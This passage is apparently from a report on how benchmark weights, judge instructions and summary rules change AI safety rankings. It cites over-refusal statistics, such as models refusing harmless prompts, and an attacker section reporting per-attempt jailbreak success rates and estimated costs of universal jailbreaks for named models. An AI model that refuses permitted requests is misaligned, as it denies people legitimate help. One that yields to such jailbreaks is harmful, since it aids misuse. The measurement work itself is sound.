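| DataAgentBench | Datasets | 9.2 points | 10 of 28 |
| AgentRewardBench | Benchmarks | 5.1 points | 2 of 6 |
| Open Agent, top 12 | Benchmarks | 2.7 points | 0 of 66 |
| tau2-bench | Service domains | 2.2 points | 6 of 6 |

The leading system kept first place on DataAgentBench, AgentRewardBench and Open Agent. As the last two rows show, a small change in scores did not always mean the ranking was certain. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the weights hardly mattered, but the four systems were too close to separate. Open Agent looks very stable, but its results are published only in groups, so Huang could not calculate the uncertainty from individual tasks.

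### Weights drawn at random

An evaluator with no particular population in mind can draw many sets of weights at random and count how often each pair of models changes order. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) used this method, among others, in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. For each of four language benchmarks, they tested between 8 and 14 models and drew 100,000 sets of prompt weights.

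On three of the benchmarks, a model's score could change by up to 10 percent. On ANLI, which tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, the top two models changed order in about half of the draws. On CNN/Daily Mail, which tests how well models summarise news articles, reversals occurred in fewer than one draw in 10,000.

The ANLI result sounds alarming, but it mostly shows that the two models were nearly tied. When an evaluator draws n weights uniformly from all the sets that sum to one, the weighted difference between two models has an average equal to their ordinary difference. Its variance is

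σ²/(n + 1),

where σ² is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between their results. The usual squared standard error of the ordinary difference is σ²/n, which is almost the same. Statisticians in fact use random weights of this kind to estimate sampling error, in a method called the Bayesian bootstrap. Reversals in half of the draws therefore mean that the ordinary difference was close to zero. Reversals in fewer than one in 10,000 mean that it was at least about 3.7 standard errors.

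Randomly weighting individual prompts is a mild test of a change in population. With 1,200 prompts, high and low weights within each type of request mostly cancel out, so the mix of types hardly changes. A real change in use shifts the weights of all similar prompts together, as when sexual content went from 25 to 86 percent in the example above. Randomly weighting a few categories or datasets can produce shifts this large, as it did in Sha and Zhao's study of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

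Ailem and colleagues also tried grouping prompts on which the same models tended to succeed or fail. They then recalculated the scores in three ways: using only the most typical prompt from each cluster, giving more weight to typical prompts, and giving more weight to unusual ones. Some models moved by as many as five places. Part of that movement may be noise, at least in the first method, because keeping only one prompt per cluster makes the test much smaller.

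These clusters depend on how models performed, so it is hard to say what population the new scores describe. On ANLI, similar explanations of the models' errors accounted for which prompts had similar results, but similar wording didn't. For example, two prompts about different subjects might both require the model to add numbers. Weighting by topic would not correct for having too many prompts with the same hidden difficulty.

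### Rankings that barely move

In other studies, reasonable changes of weight barely affect the ranking. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, compared 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with 57 subjects. One set of weights counted every subject equally, another counted every question equally, and a third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models ranked in the same order under all three, although the top model's score fell from 79.7 percent under the first to 77.6 percent under the third.

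No subject weights could reverse the order of the top two models, because Llama 3 70B beat Mixtral 8x7B in all 57 subjects, by 0.3 to 31.6 points. Hait notes that the three sets of weights are deliberately similar, and the result doesn't rule out reversals further down the list under more extreme weights. Still, if the third set starts from equal weights, it raises the favoured subjects' share of the total from 40 to 57.5 percent, which is not a trivial change.

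The weights also had little effect on rankings in *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. A model's score combines whether it completes the experiment (15 percent), how accurately it performs (35 percent) and whether its behaviour shows patterns typical of people (50 percent). The order of the four models stayed the same under three other sets of weights, including one that counts only the behavioural patterns.

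Including or excluding incomplete sessions had a larger effect. These sessions produced too little data to test at least half of the expected patterns, by weight. Fernandez and colleagues report averages with and without them.

| Model | All sessions | Sessions with enough data | Number with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 58.7 | 96 of 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 76 of 100 |
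| GPT-5.4 nano | 36.1 | 45.7 | 63 of 100 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 26.4 | 48.3 | 41 of 100 |

Leaving out the incomplete sessions lifts Qwen from last place to third, and then counting only the behavioural patterns lifts it to second. The average over all sessions is legitimate for someone who needs an agent to finish its work, and the behavioural average over completed sessions is legitimate for a psychologist who wants to know how human the agent's behaviour is when it does finish.

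*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tests seven models as managers of a simulated online clothing shop and reports that their ranking is stable under alternative weights. The score gives 70 percent of the weight to business results, 20 percent to reliability (shipping orders on time and handling returns) and 10 percent to attendance throughout the simulation. Every model had a perfect attendance score, so only business results and reliability can affect the ranking.

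The business and reliability scores give the same order for five of the six neighbouring pairs among the seven ranked models. The exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash, in fifth place with 0.440 on business and 0.719 on reliability, and GPT-5.6 Sol, in sixth with 0.398 and 0.799. If attendance stays at 10 percent of the total weight, GPT-5.6 Sol moves ahead once reliability has more than about 31 percent. Changing the business and reliability weights cannot change the order of any other two models.

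The comparison with people depends more on the weights. Human experts scored 0.708 overall, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.700. The experts were more reliable (0.944 against 0.852), while the model had slightly better business results (0.614 against 0.599). The model would have scored higher overall if reliability had less than about 13 percent of the weight instead of 20 percent. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also allowed the human participants one retry, so their small lead is weak evidence that they are better, even with the original weights.

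### Diversity and stability

In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt proposed a general explanation for results like these in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They compared a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. A benchmark is diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and stable if trivial changes don't change the overall ranking. Across 18 benchmarks, the more diverse ones were less stable.

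Part of this trade-off follows from the arithmetic of averages. If every task ranks the models in the same order, the ranking is stable because changing the weights can't alter it, but one task would be enough to find it. Adding a task that measures something different creates pairs of models whose order depends on the weights. MMLU is near the stable end for the models in Hait's comparison. A benchmark that combines refusal of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones is near the other end, because the two tend to conflict.

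Later results suggest that diversity only partly explains how much rankings change. The components of StoreBench measure quite different things, but the better models were mostly better at both. On SWE-bench, many leading systems have such close scores that even small differences between repositories can change their order. New weights can easily change a ranking when the models' strengths differ by more than their average scores do, either because the strengths differ a lot or because the averages differ very little.

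The trade-off is also less of a defect when the change of weights is meaningful. Zhang and Hardt were concerned with changes that should not matter. Rankings should be stable when two sets of weights are rival estimates of one organisation's mix of requests, but a reversal may be correct between organisations with different mixes. The bank and the helpline from the earlier example serve different people, and a benchmark that gave them the same ranking whatever their weights would hide a difference that both need to know about.

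### Weights compared with scorers

On AgentRewardBench, one of the five leaderboards above, changing the scorer affected the ranking more than changing the weights. Huang found that weighting the benchmarks equally left the order of the four agents unchanged. But replacing the human experts' judgements with those of a small language model moved first place from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-4o. The language model overestimated the success rate by 7.9 points overall, and the size of the error differed between agents.

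The best evidence for safety benchmarks comes from Khan and Hadfield-Menell, who tested 13 open models on every combination of five prompt sets and five scorers. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed fixed, and 9.9 points when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed fixed. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive rather than conclusive because the sample is small.

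Changing the prompt set alters the mix of categories, as changing the weights does, but it also replaces the requests within each category with easier or harder ones. We therefore can't attribute the 9.9 points to the weights alone.

The ranking changed mostly in the middle. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. A model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. Of the three models whose rankings changed most, two had been fine-tuned for finance and one for medicine. This is awkward for banks and hospitals, since they are most likely to consider the models whose safety rankings depend most on the test.

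Middle ranks move more for two simple reasons. A model in first place can only move down, while one in seventh can move either way. Middle-ranked models also tend to have close neighbours, so a small change in score can move them several places. The same pattern appeared in the seven-model table, where the first two places and the last never changed.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether different benchmarks rank models alike within the same category. The average correlation between rankings was 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. The prompts with the most disagreement included questions about how someone might use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise a response only if it gives usable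 instructions.

These correlations limit what reweighting can achieve. A bank that increases the weight on fraud would probably get a similar ranking from any of the five benchmarks, but an organisation that increases the weight on privacy would get a ranking that depends heavily on which benchmark's privacy prompts and scorer it uses. Even if the weight matches the organisation's needs exactly, another benchmark could give contradictory results for that category.

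The wording of a judge's instructions can move a score as much as the weights do. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests and had one language model judge them under 12 sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. Changing only the phrasing, while keeping the same structure and type of role for the judge, shifted a model's rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

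Comparing this with the four weightings requires converting the frequency scores in the seven-model table to failure rates on harmful requests. Dividing the scores by the categories' combined prevalence of 6.91 percent gives failure rates of 28.9 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 19.8 percent for Llama 3 8B.

| | Four sets of weights, seven models | Twelve sets of judge instructions, six models |
|---|---|---|
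| Average range of a model's score | 11.0 points | 13.4 points |
| Largest range | 18.1 points (Claude 3 Opus) | 24.2 points (DeepSeek V3) |
| Smallest range | 4.1 points (Llama 3 8B) | 2.1 points (GPT-4.1) |

The ranges are similar, but the comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, and 12 versions will tend to produce a wider range than four.

Both kinds of change affect scores more than rankings. In Zhang's study, switching from one version of a type of instruction to another raised the measured harm rate for all six models and more than doubled it for five, but their order stayed the same. A stricter judge tends to make every model look worse. Across all 12 sets of instructions, the average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.89, the same as the figure above for moving 20 models from equal to frequency weights. The least safe and safest models were again stable, while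 GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often changed places.

A buyer choosing between two models with a clear gap in scores can often ignore modest changes in weights or judge instructions. A regulator that requires a harm rate below 20 percent can't, because DeepSeek V3 would pass under some of the 12 sets of judge instructions and fail under others. Claude 3 Opus would pass under equal weights but fail under frequency weights.

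The judge's effect on scores also depends on the weights. In Zhang's results, the share of copyright responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 points across the 12 sets of instructions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench's prompts, so it could contribute up to 9.9 points to the variation in the models' average harm rate. The other six categories together could contribute at most 2.7 points.

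The weights also affect how much the judge's wording can change the average harm rate. The change is at most 12.6 points with the original weights, 8.2 points with equal category weights, and 3.5 points without the copyright prompts.

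## When is an average the wrong summary of safety?

In any weighted average, good results in one category offset failures in another, a property called compensation. As with HELM Safety's chemical and biological requests, a model can fail every item in a weapons category with 3 percent of the weight and still score 97 percent by passing everything else. A second model that fails 4 percent of the items in every category scores 96 percent and ranks lower, although it handles 24 of every 25 weapons requests safely. Failing every item in a category with weight W lowers the score as much as failing a fraction W/(1 − W) of the items in every other category, which is 3.1 percent here.

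Real averages hide failures this way too. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) covers ten areas of risk. Six models had average safety scores above 83 percent, but none responded safely to more than half of the prompts about privacy and impersonation.

An average lets good results offset bad ones, which is reasonable when harms add up. If a model causes 50 fewer scams a month and 10 more privacy breaches, each as harmful as a scam, fewer people suffer, and an average with suitable weights will show an improvement. An average is harder to defend when someone is looking for the model's weak points, or when good results elsewhere could not make up for a failure.

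### Accidents and attackers

Accidental risk comes from people who encounter a failure without looking for one. Their requests don't depend on where the model is weak, so a weighted average gives the failure rate they should expect. An attacker looks for weaknesses and uses them. Suppose an attacker can make the same request in ten ways, and the model fails 1 percent of the time on nine of them and 90 percent of the time on the tenth. Someone who picks a way at random succeeds 9.9 percent of the time, but an attacker who has found the tenth succeeds 90 percent of the time. The relevant quantity for attacks is therefore closer to the maximum failure rate than to the mean.

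Good results in ordinary tests don't guarantee good results under attack. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and every one scored worse under attack than in its ordinary safety test.

Attackers can also keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single attempt to defeat a model's safeguards against chemical misuse succeeds 5.7 percent of the time for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50 percent chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on the first model and 50 on the second. The difference matters if the developer bans suspicious users after 20 attempts, but much less if attackers can try thousands of times.

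An attacker's choices have limits, however. Someone who wants to write malware gains nothing from a model's willingness to produce defamation. The maximum should therefore cover only the options that serve the same goal, such as different wordings. If q_g is the share of attackers with goal g, and f_ga is the model's failure rate when they use approach a, the expected success rate of well-informed attackers is

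Σ q_g maxₐ f_ga.

This formula still averages over goals, but not over ways of reaching them. A maximum over categories describes a different attacker, one who would accept any kind of harm.

### One set of results, seven summaries

The next table shows the percentage of safe responses for three invented models in five equally weighted categories. The last column shows the percentage of items on which all five responses were safe, assuming an evaluator gave the model each item in five different wordings.

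| Model | Fraud | Hate | Privacy | Self-harm | Weapons | Safe in all five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 55 | 86 |
| J | 90 | 90 | 88 | 88 | 84 | 62 |
| K | 97 | 96 | 95 | 75 | 75 | 80 |

Each summary of these results answers a different question.

| Summary | What it estimates | H | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Safe responses to a request from a random category | 90.6 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
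| Worst category | Safe responses where the model is weakest | 55 | 84 | 75 |
| Worst response per item | Requests that stay safe however an attacker words them | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| Mean of the two worst categories | Safe responses in the model's weak areas | 77 | 86 | 75 |
| Veto below 70 in any category, then mean | Average safety among acceptable models | Excluded | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| Geometric mean | Related to the chance of five safe responses, one per category | 88.4 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
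| Harmonic mean | Related to the number of tries needed for a safe response | 85.6 | 87.9 | 86.3 |

H ranks first on three of the summaries and J on the other four. But J ranks last when each item is scored by its worst response, because its failures are spread over many items. An attacker who can reword a request will succeed on 38 percent of the items against J but only 14 percent against H.

An evaluator could also rank J above H by raising the weight on weapons from 20 to 27 percent and splitting the rest equally among the other categories. But no fixed weights can reproduce the worst-category score in general, because the weakest category differs between models.

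A tail mean, such as the average of the two worst categories, is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the mean of each model's worst one, three and five sub-tasks alongside the ordinary mean. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the overall mean for multi-turn conversations exceeded the mean for the two weakest risk mechanisms by a median of 0.73 scale points across 13 models. GLM-4-9B scored 0.61 overall and −0.85 on its weakest mechanisms.

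A veto prevents high scores in other areas from making up for a score below a chosen threshold. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies vetoes to AI advice for operators of industrial plants. A recommended action must pass several checks, including checks on its evidence, the system's understanding of the hazard, the system's authority to act and the likely physical consequences. An action that fails any check gets no overall score, even if the system diagnosed the fault correctly. Only actions that pass every check are ranked by usefulness. The drawback is that a veto can treat two models very differently when their scores are almost the same. In the invented example, it would exclude a model at 69 percent on weapons but not one at 70 percent, although no sample of ordinary size could tell them apart.

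Geometric and harmonic means reduce how much a high rate in one category can compensate for a low rate in another, without setting a threshold. The geometric mean of five rates is the fifth root of their product, so it ranks the models by their chance of responding safely to all five requests when given one from each category. That chance is 54 percent for H, 53 percent for J and 50 percent for K. If a model responds safely with probability p, a user needs 1/p tries on average to get a safe response. The harmonic mean is highest for the model that needs the fewest tries, averaged across categories. Few people need to know that about harmful requests, so the harmonic mean is mainly useful as a penalty for uneven results. The penalty is mild unless a rate is close to zero. A model with one category at 50 percent and nine at 100 percent still has a harmonic mean of 91 percent.

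### A dashboard with a choice of summaries

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents a dashboard that lets readers choose between an average and a worst-case score. It groups 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks under the four main risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For every item, each model is tested on four altered versions and one longer, realistic scenario. The worst-case score takes the lowest of these scores for each item and then averages over items.

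Scoring models by their worst case instead of their average lowered the scores of the 18 models by 15 to 37 points but hardly changed their order. Only five of the 153 pairs swapped places, and the average scores in each of those pairs were within 2.4 points of each other. The largest change involved Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, which both averaged 72.4. In the worst case, Llama scored 35.8 and Gemma 50.3, so Llama's behaviour depended much more on how the request was presented.

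Some drop in the scores is inevitable, because the lowest of five results can't be higher than their average. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 91 on the original scenarios and 85 on the altered versions. If every score were a pass or fail and failures were independent, the model would pass all five versions of about 47 percent of items. Its worst-case score was 73, which suggests that its failures were concentrated on the same items.

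The worst-case view still lets a high score on one risk offset a low score on another, because the overall score is the plain average of the four. Anthropic's models, for example, scored 85.7 on weapons, 59.8 on manipulation and 73.5 overall. Ranking the nine developers by their lowest risk score instead would reverse the order of two of the 36 pairs. But manipulation is the lowest score for seven of the nine, so this ranking would mostly compare developers on manipulation and hardly at all on weapons. The manipulation tests include whether a model notices that a famous quotation has the wrong author. The ranking also assumes that a score of 60 is equally bad for every risk, which is doubtful when the scores come from different tests.

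### Combining safety with capability

The dashboard also lets readers include a model's capability, on the grounds that a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If s is the safety score and c the capability score, both out of 100, the combined score is

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

This is a weighted geometric mean, and the reader chooses the exponent w. Raising w from 0 to 1 shifts all the weight from safety to lack of capability. Suppose one model scores 80 on safety and 60 on capability, and another scores 40 on safety and 20 on capability. They tie at w = 0.5, and at higher values of w the less capable model ranks as safer despite behaving worse.

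*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, counts capability in a model's favour. The paper considers three ways to combine safety x and capability y, both scored from 0 to 1. The table applies them to an uneven and a balanced model.

| Method | x = 0.5, y = 0.9 | x = 0.7, y = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, (x + y)/2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2) | 0.73 | 0.70 |
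| Distance to the ideal, 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2) | 0.64 | 0.70 |

They chose the third method because it rewards balance, but it still lets a high score on one measure offset much of a low score on the other. A model with perfect capability and a safety score of 0.5 gets 0.65, which beats a model with 0.6 on both. The combined score measures overall quality, which may help a company choose a product, but a regulator could not use it to measure risk. For the two models in the dashboard example, it gives 0.68 to the more capable one and 0.29 to the other, whereas the dashboard's formula can produce a tie or rank the more capable model lower.

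Readers can also compare models without choosing an exponent. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* uses a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most models in the set were reasoning models. The European Commission's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes two triggers, one based on capability and the other on safety benchmarks. Separate triggers show whether a model raises concern because of what it can do or because of how it behaves.

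### Ranking models by the cost of an attack

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures the strength of safeguards by estimating what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A universal jailbreak is a reusable attack that works on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five domains, four concerning weapons and one concerning cyber attacks. In July 2026 the estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for those two above $14,000.

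This measure suits adversarial risk because a developer can't improve it by refusing more requests of a kind that the model already handles well. But the headline figure can be higher than the cost in the weakest domain, because it counts an attack that works in several domains only once. For Grok 4.5, an attack on the cyber domain alone cost $24, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who wants help only with hacking.

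The result also depends on the attacker's skill. Among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal against Grok and 18 against Gemini, a ratio of 3.5. Among 500 expert-guided attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini, a ratio of 1.7. Gemini's relative advantage over Grok is therefore much smaller against an expert.

FAR.AI also publishes a minimal standard, which works like a veto. A model that fails it is open to attacks that other developers already know how to stop. Passing doesn't show that a model is secure, since the tests leave out many attacks. The two models with no successful attacks tie on this evidence, even if one is much harder to defeat.

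### How AILuminate grades a model

MLCommons has used both a minimum and an average for its overall grade. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a trial version that graded models on seven hazards and used the lowest grade as the overall grade, to reduce the risk of overstating a model's safety. Pooling all the responses would have given the hate category 63 percent of the weight, because it had 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts.

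The first full version, AILuminate 1.0, pools responses and grades systems by the percentage that violate its standard, both overall and for each of 12 hazards, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Most grades depend on how this percentage compares with that of a reference system based on two small open models. "Very Good" means less than half as many violations as the reference, and "Poor" means more than three times as many.

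Good results on most hazards can therefore raise the overall grade of a model that does badly on one. Suppose each hazard has the same number of prompts and the reference system violates the standard 2 percent of the time on each. A model that violates it 10 percent of the time on weapons and never on the other 11 hazards has an overall rate of 0.83 percent, which earns "Very Good". Its grade for weapons is "Poor". MLCommons publishes both grades, but a buyer who requires only an overall "Very Good" would miss the problem.

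### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe by most of the measures above, so many evaluators also aim to avoid over-refusal. The two aims conflict because models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, as the correlations reported earlier showed.

Emmerson and colleagues show results for legitimate security questions on their dashboard but give them no weight. The nine developers' ranking on these questions is nearly the reverse of their ranking on cyber offence. The table gives a weighted average of the two scores, with each developer's rank in brackets.

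| Weight on answering legitimate questions | Anthropic | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3 (1) | 71.2 (2) | 10.2 (9) |
| 25% | 68.6 (2) | 72.6 (1) | 32.4 (9) |
| 50% | 64.0 (6) | 74.1 (1) | 54.5 (9) |
| 75% | 59.3 (9) | 75.5 (3) | 76.7 (1) |

Anthropic ranks first if legitimate questions have less than about 9 percent of the weight and last if they have more than about 59 percent. The right weight depends on how often each type of request occurs and how bad each error is. Suppose an organisation receives ten legitimate questions that look harmful for every harmful request, and considers an unsafe answer 20 times as bad as a needless refusal. Legitimate questions should then have 10/(10 + 20), or one-third, of the weight, and Anthropic would rank neither first nor last.

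Another way to handle the conflict is to publish two scores but rank by one. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on similar topics and ranks models only by the risk of their responses to the harmful prompts. Among the older models on its list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 13.0, but refused 21.1 percent of the harmless prompts, more than any other. DeepSeek R1 had the highest risk score, 74.4, and the lowest refusal rate, 0.5 percent. DeepSeek would come out ahead in a weighted average of the two measures only if over-refusal had more than about 75 percent of the weight.

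The way Scale AI scores blocked prompts is a more serious problem. It records no harm when a provider's filter blocks a harmful prompt, and no refusal when the filter blocks a harmless one. A provider that blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect score on both measures.

Some evaluators build the balance between safety and over-refusal into the score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that combines refusal of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones. HiveTrace's *Methodology* describes a leaderboard for guard models, which are filters that label content as safe or harmful. The leaderboard uses the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content a filter catches and the share of safe content it lets through. A filter that blocks everything scores 0, whereas a simple average would give it 50 percent. HiveTrace also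 uses harmonic means to combine related datasets, then takes a geometric mean across groups, which it says penalises imbalance more strongly. The geometric mean does penalise imbalance more than an ordinary average, but less than the harmonic mean.

### The case for averages

Worst-case scores are noisier than averages, and they also overstate a model's weakness. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of failing on each prompt, whatever the category. On a benchmark like SORRY-Bench, with 44 categories of ten prompts, its worst category would have an expected observed failure rate of about 35 percent by chance alone, while its average would still be about 10 percent. Adding more categories of the same size would raise the expected worst-case rate further, even though the model had not changed.

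A minimum can also depend on a few responses. In MLCommons' trial version, the weapons category had 2,290 prompts, and the reference model failed on 0.3 percent of them, or about seven. A model could fail on about three and still earn the second-best grade. One more failure could lower its weapons grade and therefore its overall grade. Human raters agreed with the automatic judge on only 358 of 660 responses that it had flagged as unsafe, so a single mistake by the judge could easily decide the result.

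Scoring each item by its worst response multiplies the judge's false alarms, as repeated runs do. With five versions of each item, a false alarm rate of 2 percent per response becomes about 10 percent per item if the judge's errors are independent. The altered versions can also be faulty. When Emmerson and colleagues asked a human rater to check a sample, 17 percent of the altered prompts no longer tested the same harm as the original, and the figure was 33 percent for manipulation.

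Summaries that use only the worst result also discard information. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), every model gave at least one harmful response, so ranking the models by their single worst response would have produced a tie, even though some failed much more often than others. A worst-category score discards less, but it still doesn't change if a developer halves the failure rate in 11 of 12 categories and the weakest one stays the same.

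These objections are strongest when the evaluator finds the worst category by looking at the results. An evaluator who decides in advance that weapons must pass a separate threshold avoids the bias that comes from picking the lowest score, and can write enough weapons prompts to make the result reliable. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of rare failures, 300 independent prompts without a failure would support an upper limit of 1 percent on the failure rate for prompts of that kind. The other categories can still go into an average, which will be more precise than any of their individual scores.

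## How should weights be chosen, reported and checked?

The right weights depend on the decision the score will inform, and one benchmark often informs several. MLCommons offers its AILuminate safety results to developers, purchasers, standards bodies and policymakers (MLCommons, *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*). *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) divides evaluations by purpose into development, selection, deployment and research, and notes that these purposes often have conflicting design priorities. Four common decisions show how much the estimands can differ.

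| Decision | What the score should estimate | Who can set the weights | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking research methods | How much a method reduces failures across many harms | Benchmark makers, before testing | Some also develop methods that they want to rank well |
| Buying a chatbot | Expected harm from the buyer's own traffic | The buyer | Pays for some failures, but may care more about lawsuits than about harm to users |
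| Approving a release | Expected harm across all users, and the failure rate in each dangerous category | An outside reviewer, with the developer's traffic data | The developer gains from approval |
| Setting a legal threshold | The failure rate on one fixed mix of requests | Legislators or a regulator | Companies press for a mix on which they pass |

Researchers comparing methods have no particular deployment in mind, so equal category weights are reasonable if everyone uses the same ones. A buyer should base the weights on its own mix of requests and view of severity.

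Only the developer releasing a model has full records of how often people make each type of request. Severity is a value judgement, and the developer has no special authority to make it for everyone else. A developer that supplies the frequencies and also chooses the severity ratios can look for a plausible combination that lets its model pass. An outside reviewer should therefore set the ratios and separate limits for the most dangerous categories, and should be able to check the frequencies.

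A legal threshold applies to a model's score rather than its rank, so the law has to specify the mix of prompts, the scoring rule and how to account for sampling error. Suppose the limit is a 20 percent failure rate and a model fails on 18 percent of 400 independent prompts. The 95 percent interval runs from 14 to 22 percent. The model passes if the law uses the observed rate, but fails if the law requires the whole interval to lie below the limit. With 1,600 prompts and the same observed rate, the model would pass under either rule.

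### Duplicate benchmarks and missing scores

A suite of benchmarks can become biased without anyone intending it. Suppose a suite averages five benchmarks equally and one of them tests jailbreaks. If its makers add three more jailbreak benchmarks because the topic is popular, jailbreaks go from 20 to 50 percent of the score. A developer whose model resists jailbreaks well would have a reason to propose those additions.

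Developers can improve an average more simply by leaving out a benchmark, which sets its weight to zero, than by adjusting the weights. If a model fails on 4, 6, 8, 12 and 30 percent of the prompts in five benchmarks, its average failure rate is 12 percent. Its developer can halve that to 6 percent by reporting only the first three.

Readers can seldom check such a selection against independent results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time.

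### Weights that copies cannot inflate

Merging exact duplicates is easy, but most related benchmarks overlap only in part. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose weights that depend on the distance between tasks, so that similar tasks share their influence. They require five things of such a rule:

- Every task has some weight.
- Tasks in symmetrical positions have equal weights.
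- Nearly identical tasks have nearly equal weights.
- A small change to the tasks changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of a task changes the weights only of tasks close to it.

Their method resembles dividing up the space around the tasks. Suppose three tasks lie on a line at positions 0, 10 and 10.2, and each point within one unit of a task is shared equally among all the tasks within one unit of it. The isolated task receives 2 units of length and the two neighbours receive 1.1 each, out of a total of 4.2. Each neighbour therefore has 26 percent of the weight, and together they have 52 percent, compared with 67 percent under equal weighting. As the neighbours move apart, their shares rise smoothly to a third each.

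A stricter rule would keep a cluster's total weight fixed however many copies it contains. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that this conflicts with treating near-copies alike. Suppose three close tasks together have half the weight. If two of them are far closer to each other than to the third, the stricter rule gives those two an eighth each and the third a quarter. If all three are equally close, each gets a sixth. The three tasks can be arbitrarily close together in both cases, so a tiny change in the tasks could move the third task's weight from a quarter to a sixth.

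The first method works for distances in ordinary geometric space. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extend the idea to any measure of distance. One version of their method links any two items closer than a cut-off, groups items that have exactly the same neighbours, and gives each group an equal share. It then averages the resulting weights over many cut-offs. Their main example is a news feed flooded with variations of one message. Under equal weighting, an attacker who adds enough messages can take almost the whole feed. Under this method, the campaign's share has an upper limit that depends on how much the messages differ, not on how many there are.

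With either method, the user has to supply the distances between tasks, and so has to decide which tasks are similar. A measure based on wording could place a question about killing a computer process next to one about killing a person. Equal weights also involve an assumption about similarity. Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out that equal weights suit a set of tasks that are all equally different, all alike, or otherwise symmetrical.

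### Balance of Benchmarks

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, apply the idea to scores that developers publish. They collected 5,371 scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which fill only 10.3 percent of the possible combinations. Their method, BoB, first fits a curve for each benchmark that relates its scores to a shared scale of ability, much as item response theory does for items. An embedding model then turns each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, and the angle between two such lists serves as the distance d between the benchmarks. The weight of benchmark i is proportional to 1/ρᵢ, where

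ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2h²),

and h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. The sum includes the benchmark itself, which contributes 1. A benchmark unlike any other therefore has ρ = 1 and a full unit of weight before the weights are scaled to sum to one. If the suite lists it five times, each listing has ρ = 5 and a fifth of a unit, so the five together still have one unit.

Lin and Lin tested the method by adding four copies of a benchmark and measuring how many places each model moved in the ranking. In some tests, the copies had scores for only some of the models that had a score on the original.

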